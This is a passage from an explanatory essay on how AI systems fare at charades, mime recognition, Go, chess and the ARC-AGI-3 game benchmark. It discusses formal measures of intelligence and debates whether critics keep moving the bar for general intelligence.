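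4. They made ten versions of each mime by changing the camera angle, the character or the background. The character could also be a woman or someone in a spacesuit, and the background could be blank, helpful or misleading. For a basketball shot, the helpful background was a basketball court and the misleading one was a living room.

Sixty people and six models first answered in their own words or chose from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the man in ordinary clothes.

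| | Blank, four options | Blank, own words | Helpful, own words | Misleading, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (3B) | 34.9 | 2.3 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL 2.5 (8B) | 31.4 | 2.3 | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 |

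Answering in one's own words is closer to charades, and the best model named about one mime in five that way. When choosing from four options, several models did little better than the 25% expected by chance. People did about equally well whatever the background, but the models relied on it heavily. The same models almost always chose correctly from four options when they saw ordinary films of the same actions, with the barbell or basketball in view. They had apparently learned to recognise the objects and places that go with an action better than the movement itself.

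Cho and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe each movement before guessing. With a blank background, 70% of its descriptions were partly or completely wrong. For example, it described a man drinking from a cup as holding a phone to his ear. It described the movement correctly and then misinterpreted it in only 13% of cases. So, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, the main obstacle was seeing what the body was doing, which people do without effort.

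Showing GPT-4o Mini three solved examples raised its score on multiple-choice questions from 41.9% to 74.4%. But its score fell slightly, to 9.3%, when it had to answer in its own words. The examples seem to have made it better at picking a likely option but not much better at recognising a mime.

MIME probably understates what the best models of its time could do, because it tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, which were cheaper versions of their makers' models. *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on 806 questions about 101 mime performances from YouTube. People answered 86.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.3% for GPT-4o. On questions about which object or activity the performer was imagining, people scored 89.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.4%.

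Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on questions about what the characters believed or wanted, with 54.7%. This was more because the questions contained easier clues than because it understood minds better than gestures. Without the video, it answered 32.0% of these questions correctly from the wording alone, compared with 4.4% of the questions about imagined objects. Watching the video added 23 percentage points on the questions about beliefs and wants and 24 on those about imagined objects.

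Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 8 points higher overall than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so models were getting better at guessing. Apparently nobody has published results on either test for models released in 2026, and current models may score much higher than the 2025 results.

### Acting for people to guess

An actor in charades has to invent a mime and then perform it clearly. Most experiments with robots have tested only the performance. In *Coherency in One-Shot Gesture Recognition* (2017), ten people watched a Baxter robot make gestures from a small fixed set and identified 92.5% of them. *Iconic Gestures for Robot Avatars, Recognition and Integration with Speech* compared a robot's gestures with the same gestures performed by a person. Viewers picked a correct picture 80.2% of the time for the robot and 94.3% for the person, while guessing at random would have scored 33%. Robots can make gestures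 that people understand, at least when viewers choose from a short list and someone else has supplied the gesture.

*EMOTION* (2024) went further by having a model generate new movements for a humanoid robot from a few examples. Viewers found some of them natural, but 14 comments were about how easy the gestures were to understand or misread. Two viewers thought the robot's gesture for "stop" meant it wanted to touch or shove something. The gestures were also everyday ones, which are much easier to plan than a mime of a book title.

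Video generators don't have the limits of a robot's body, but Cho and colleagues failed when they tried to use them to make MIME. They asked OpenAI's Sora, Runway and the open model Hunyuan for videos of people miming actions such as typing, fencing and archery. The generators usually included the object being mimed, even when the request explicitly excluded it. When Sora did leave out the fencing equipment, the person's movements looked like dancing. The generators had the same weakness as the models that guessed, since they tied each action to its usual objects. These trials were informal and used early 2025 versions, so they are weak evidence about newer generators.

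The part of acting in charades that depends most on theory of mind is working out from a teammate's wrong guess what they misunderstood, and changing the mime to correct it. None of these experiments tested this, and no published experiment appears to have measured whether a machine can do it with people and unfamiliar titles.

### Sketches and word clues

Pictionary tests some of the same abilities as charades but doesn't require a body, because players draw a word instead of miming it. *Game of Sketches* (Sarvadevabhatla, Surya and colleagues, 2018) presents an early Pictionary model that guessed repeatedly as a person drew. Some of its mistakes resembled human ones. The model only guessed words and did not have to choose what to draw.

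*Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (2026) proposes a word game for language models that depends more on judging what others know. One player, the setter, chooses a secret word and reveals its first letter. A guesser then gives a clue to some word that begins with that letter. If the setter works out the clue, the round ends and the guessers gain nothing. If the setter fails and another guesser succeeds, the setter must reveal the next letter of the secret word.

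Suppose the secret word is "planet" and the first letter is P. The clue "a black and white bear" is useless because the setter will immediately say "panda", but if a clue is too obscure, the other guesser will miss it too. A good clue relies on something the other guesser knows and the setter does not, such as a joke from earlier in the conversation. The game therefore isolates one skill that charades needs, choosing a clue to suit a particular person, and can test it in text alone.

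### Mitchell's statement in 2026

Mitchell's 2021 judgement that charades requires abilities "far beyond" AI no longer holds for language. Cicero negotiated with people in English in 2022, and general-purpose models now read instructions, discuss titles and explain their guesses. A charades program would no longer need its own store of knowledge about books, films and fishing.

The evidence on theory of mind is mixed. Cicero coordinated with people well enough to win, but its weak persuasion suggests it was poor at judging what would change another player's mind. In mime, a program also has to infer a person's thoughts from movement alone, and the best model in *MimeQA* still did far worse than people in 2025.

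The museum robot shows that machines had also made some progress with gestures before Mitchell wrote. Her statement is fair if she meant charades as people play it, with any title and any mime. By that standard, machines were still clearly weak at recognising mimes in the latest published tests, and even weaker at inventing them.

Nobody has published a test of the complete game of charades. A suitable test would give a machine titles it had not practised, let it act and guess with people who had never played with it, and compare its results with those of children under the same time limit. An animated figure could do the acting, so the test would not need a better robot. Until someone runs it, calling charades "far beyond" machines is probably too strong for 2026, but nobody has shown that a machine can play as well as a child.

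## General-purpose models at Go, and tests built from many games

The argument over AlphaGo was about whether a program that plays Go well has any wider intelligence. Language models make it possible to test the reverse, whether a program with wide abilities can play Go well. They can write code, solve mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject, but their developers did not build them to play Go, and the models of early 2025 chose worse moves than a beginner would. Meanwhile, researchers who want to measure general intelligence have moved from single games to large sets of games, including some that nobody has played before.

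### Language models at Go

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,000 positions from full-size games. KataGo had listed up to ten candidate moves for each position, and an answer counted as correct if it was on the list. For comparison, they ran versions of KataGo that imitate human players of different ranks.

| Player | Answers on KataGo's list |
|---|---|
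| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Imitation of a beginner (18 kyu) | 67.4% |
| Imitation of a 1-dan amateur | 79.7% |
| Imitation of top players (9 dan) | 87.8% |
| LoGos, a language model trained on Go | 88.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models, found a listed move about half as often as the imitation beginner. Being good at mathematics did not help, since DeepSeek-R1 did only half as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Go despite solving 97.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics test to Claude's 79.8%.

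All three general models came out in early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. The format also made the task harder, and most people would play badly with it too. The models received the game as a list of moves such as Q16 and D16, so they had to work out where the stones stood and which had been captured.

The scoring was generous, though, since even the imitation beginner found a listed move two times in three. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) counts only KataGo's first choice as correct, and strong amateurs' moves matched it just 39.5% of the time. Neither percentage measures playing strength directly, because a single blunder can lose a game despite a hundred good moves.

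LoGos, the last entry in the table, is an ordinary language model that Ma and colleagues trained further on Go in two stages.

1. KataGo analysed ten million positions. Software turned each analysis into a short text that names the player to move, goes through several candidates and picks one. The model learned from these texts together with worked solutions in mathematics and programming.
2. The model then practised by reinforcement learning. It reasoned in words about a position and proposed a move, and it earned the highest reward for KataGo's favourite and smaller ones for moves further down the list.

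Both stages were necessary. Models that skipped the first and learned from rewards alone never reached the level of the beginner-level model trained by imitation, so general reasoning ability was not enough to find good Go moves by trial and error. LoGos also had trouble keeping track of long games until its developers included a grid of the current position in each question.

LoGos scored slightly higher than the imitation of top players, but this is weak evidence that it plays better than they do. It learned from KataGo's choices, and moves scored better in the test for agreeing with KataGo, whereas the imitations had learned to play like people. Its explanations are much less reliable than its moves. When strong amateurs checked 226 of its answers, the move was right in 96.5% of them and the explanation in only about 55%. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found a related fault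 in a later version, which tended to favour moves it labelled as atari (a threat to capture stones on the next turn) even when the threat was not worth making.

### Chess and Connect Four

Results for newer models are easier to find in chess. Google's Kaggle division runs Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's chess contest, in which each pair of models played 40 games. A model sees the position and the earlier moves but not a list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it gets three more tries and loses the game if none is legal.

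Language models had serious trouble following the rules a year earlier. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 proposed an illegal move 18.4% of the time when it had to work out the legal moves itself, and 1.6% when it was given a list. A small chess network that imitates modest amateurs finished above every language model in that contest. Models have since improved, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 models were far stronger at chess than the previous generation.

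General-purpose models are still much weaker than specialist programs. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". By October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had trained a chess language model with four billion weights to a rating of 2697, the level of a typical grandmaster. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), they report that it is substantially stronger than all the leading general models, which have about a thousand times as many weights.

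Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, gives a simpler comparison. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) matched leading models against a player that used Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had brought Go programs to amateur strength before AlphaGo. Each model played ten games, and none won a game. They lost after an average of about ten of their own moves, although a good player can last for twenty.

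The performance of general models also varies greatly from one game to another. In Game Arena's chess ratings of early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was 1,089 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a gap at which Claude's expected score is about one point in 500 games. At poker, Claude Opus 4.5 made a profit against the other entrants and Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

### Breadth without Go, and Go without breadth

In machines, neither strength at Go nor breadth of ability is a reliable sign of the other. KataGo plays Go better than any person but can do nothing else, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do many things, chose worse Go moves than a program imitating a beginner.

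The two cases are not quite symmetrical, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks. A clever adult who has never played Go also plays badly, so a better objection to a general model would be that it could not learn the game when given the chance. LoGos partly answers that objection, because it learned to choose strong moves and still scored 96.5% on the mathematics test, slightly more than a standard model built on the same base. But it needed ten million positions that a specialist Go program had already analysed, which is very different from how a person learns a game.

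A general model with access to a computer could also win by installing KataGo, which is free, and playing the moves it recommends. Or it could write its own Go program. Monte Carlo tree search fits into a short program, and Wu trained KataGo on fairly modest hardware.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has done something similar on a small scale. When it could run code, it wrote separate tools for each unfamiliar puzzle game it met, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols.

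Installing KataGo would show only that a model can operate software. Writing and training a strong Go program from a description of the rules would be much better evidence of general ability, even if the model could not judge a Go position itself. The model's own score at Go would then be a poor measure of what it can accomplish.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Two formal accounts of intelligence explain why success at one game should count for so little. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the first in 2007. They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as its average success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

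$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all these environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only four environments, with programs of 2, 3, 4 and 10 bits, and the longest is Go against a strong opponent. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A Go specialist scores 1 at Go and 0 elsewhere, for a total of about 0.001. A generalist that scores 0.6 in each of the simpler environments and only 0.1 at Go gets

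$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{16}\right) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.263,$$

about 270 times as much. A real program for Go and a strong opponent would need far more than 10 bits, so the specialist would do even worse.

The formula captures the idea that intelligence is success across many settings, but nobody can calculate it because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. The weighting is questionable too, because the shortest programs produce very simple environments, so an agent could earn much of its score in trivial settings. The measure also doesn't account for where an ability came from, so an agent that learns a game quickly gets no more credit than one whose designers built in the winning strategy.

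### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made the source of an ability central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. His full definition uses program lengths, like Legg and Hutter's, but its main idea is roughly this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{practice}}$$

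The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations differ from those the system has already met. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990. The score is divided by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first scores 50 times as high. As practice increases without limit, the score approaches zero, whatever the final skill.

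By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games count heavily against it. Lee Sedol played far fewer, but everything he knew before he first saw a Go board also counts against him. Nobody knows how to measure a person's built-in knowledge and a program's in the same units, so neither can be scored this way.

Chollet instead designed a test meant to hold knowledge and practice roughly constant. In the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version in March 2025.

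It became possible again to practise for the test. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the codes. The foundation concludes that the model had probably trained on a lot of material from the test. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and practise on those.

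The paper claims that memorisation and retrieval allowed AI to reach superhuman performance at tasks like Go. That understates what AlphaGo did, since its value network evaluated new positions almost as well as those it had trained on. Chollet's own objection about the amount of practice AI needed is stronger.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not matter. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

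There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones for testing. Designers had to avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the frequent statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

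The scoring rewards efficient learning. If successful human players typically need $h$ actions on a level and the machine needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right),$$

in the form that *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that plays these games, gives it. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and five times as many earns 4%, at which point the official test stops the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15.

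Suppose people need 10 actions on every level. A machine completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so for the whole game it gets

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{15} \approx 11\%.$$

A low score can thus hide partial success, but the first scores were very low. In the foundation's revised figures of April 2026, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would score about the same if it finished only the first of five levels in every game and took nearly four times as many actions as a person.

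### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory methods, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

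Memory made more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and reasoning set to maximum. The article also criticises a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the lower score came from the standard harness.

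But the headline goes too far. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, and that improvement came from the model. Better memory alone also doesn't seem enough to explain 99.9%, since tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%, though OpenAI's tripled scores may come from a different set of games.

The standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but OpenAI's is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to cope with the standard harness, but now publishes results from both.

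With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus small bonuses.

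Harnesses can also include human help. When researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore excludes harnesses made for its test from the official ranking. Strands Agents, which makes such software, says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its product, but this is a company's claim about its own tool.

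### Collections of familiar games

ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games unfamiliar by leaving out language, negotiation and other players. Game Arena instead uses games that people already know. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results up to November 2026 for 39 models in ten games. The games include chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and a word game for teams, but not Go.

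Each game counts equally towards the overall rating. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313, while the lowest model had 78. These differences are smaller than they look. Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon means it would win about 59% of the time, and it would lose roughly one game in eight to the lowest model.

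A single rating also hides how uneven the models are. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal overall ratings in an earlier release, but Opus beat Sol at checkers and similar board games (though not at chess), and Sol won at poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the rating assumes one underlying strength across all the games, but they found that combining the results in other ways changed the order of the models little.

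Game Arena's ratings compare models only with each other, so they cannot show whether any model has reached human level. Most of the games are old, and the models' training data includes a great deal about them. A high rating is therefore good evidence of broad skill but poor evidence of the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure. A test that met Legg and Hutter's ideal would need the variety of Game Arena, the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3, and an enormous number of environments that are not games.

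### Whether critics keep moving the bar

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, and its president, Greg Kamradt, described it as "a meaningful step change" in a statement published by OpenAI. But ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

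People had said much the same about Go in 2016, and anyone who has followed both arguments may suspect that critics will never accept a result. Chess was supposed to need general intelligence until Deep Blue won, and then Go was. ARC-AGI-1 was followed by ARC-AGI-2 and then ARC-AGI-3. The foundation openly looks for tasks that machines still fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that each version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between machines and people "definitionally a moving target". Choosing tasks this way will always show a gap until there are none left that machines fail.

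The complaint is strongest when it concerns the whole series of results. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a Go victory that was 1.5 times as likely if general intelligence was near raised the belief in an early date only from 20% to about 27%. Five independent successes like this would multiply the odds by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ and raise the belief to about 65%. A critic who dismisses each result as too small to matter would miss this combined effect. The successes are not independent, since Go programs built on chess programs and the three ARC tests resemble each other, so the true combined effect is smaller, but it is still larger than the effect of any one result.

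The defence is that each test was too narrow, and that people could check this. Deep Blue could not explain checkmate to a beginner, and AlphaGo could not play chess. It made sense to drop Hofstadter's claim about chess, and similar claims about Go, once specialist programs had refuted them.

Replacing a test that has become too easy does not change the definition of what it measures. Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning has stayed much the same since 2019, while the puzzles used to test it have changed. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Yet the launch paper said that the official ranking should help the public to "accurately" sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. If so, and a score of 0.5% was a sign that models were far from that level, a score of 99.9% has to be a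 sign that they are closer.

The defence is convincing for Go, because AlphaGo obviously lacked other abilities and nobody had to change a definition to see it. It is less convincing for Astra, because the model that mastered ARC-AGI-3 also writes software, does advanced mathematics and plays ten other games fairly well. Critics can no longer show that the system is narrow just by showing that the test is. They now have to name something that people can learn and Astra cannot. ARC Prize has begun to look for it, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves.
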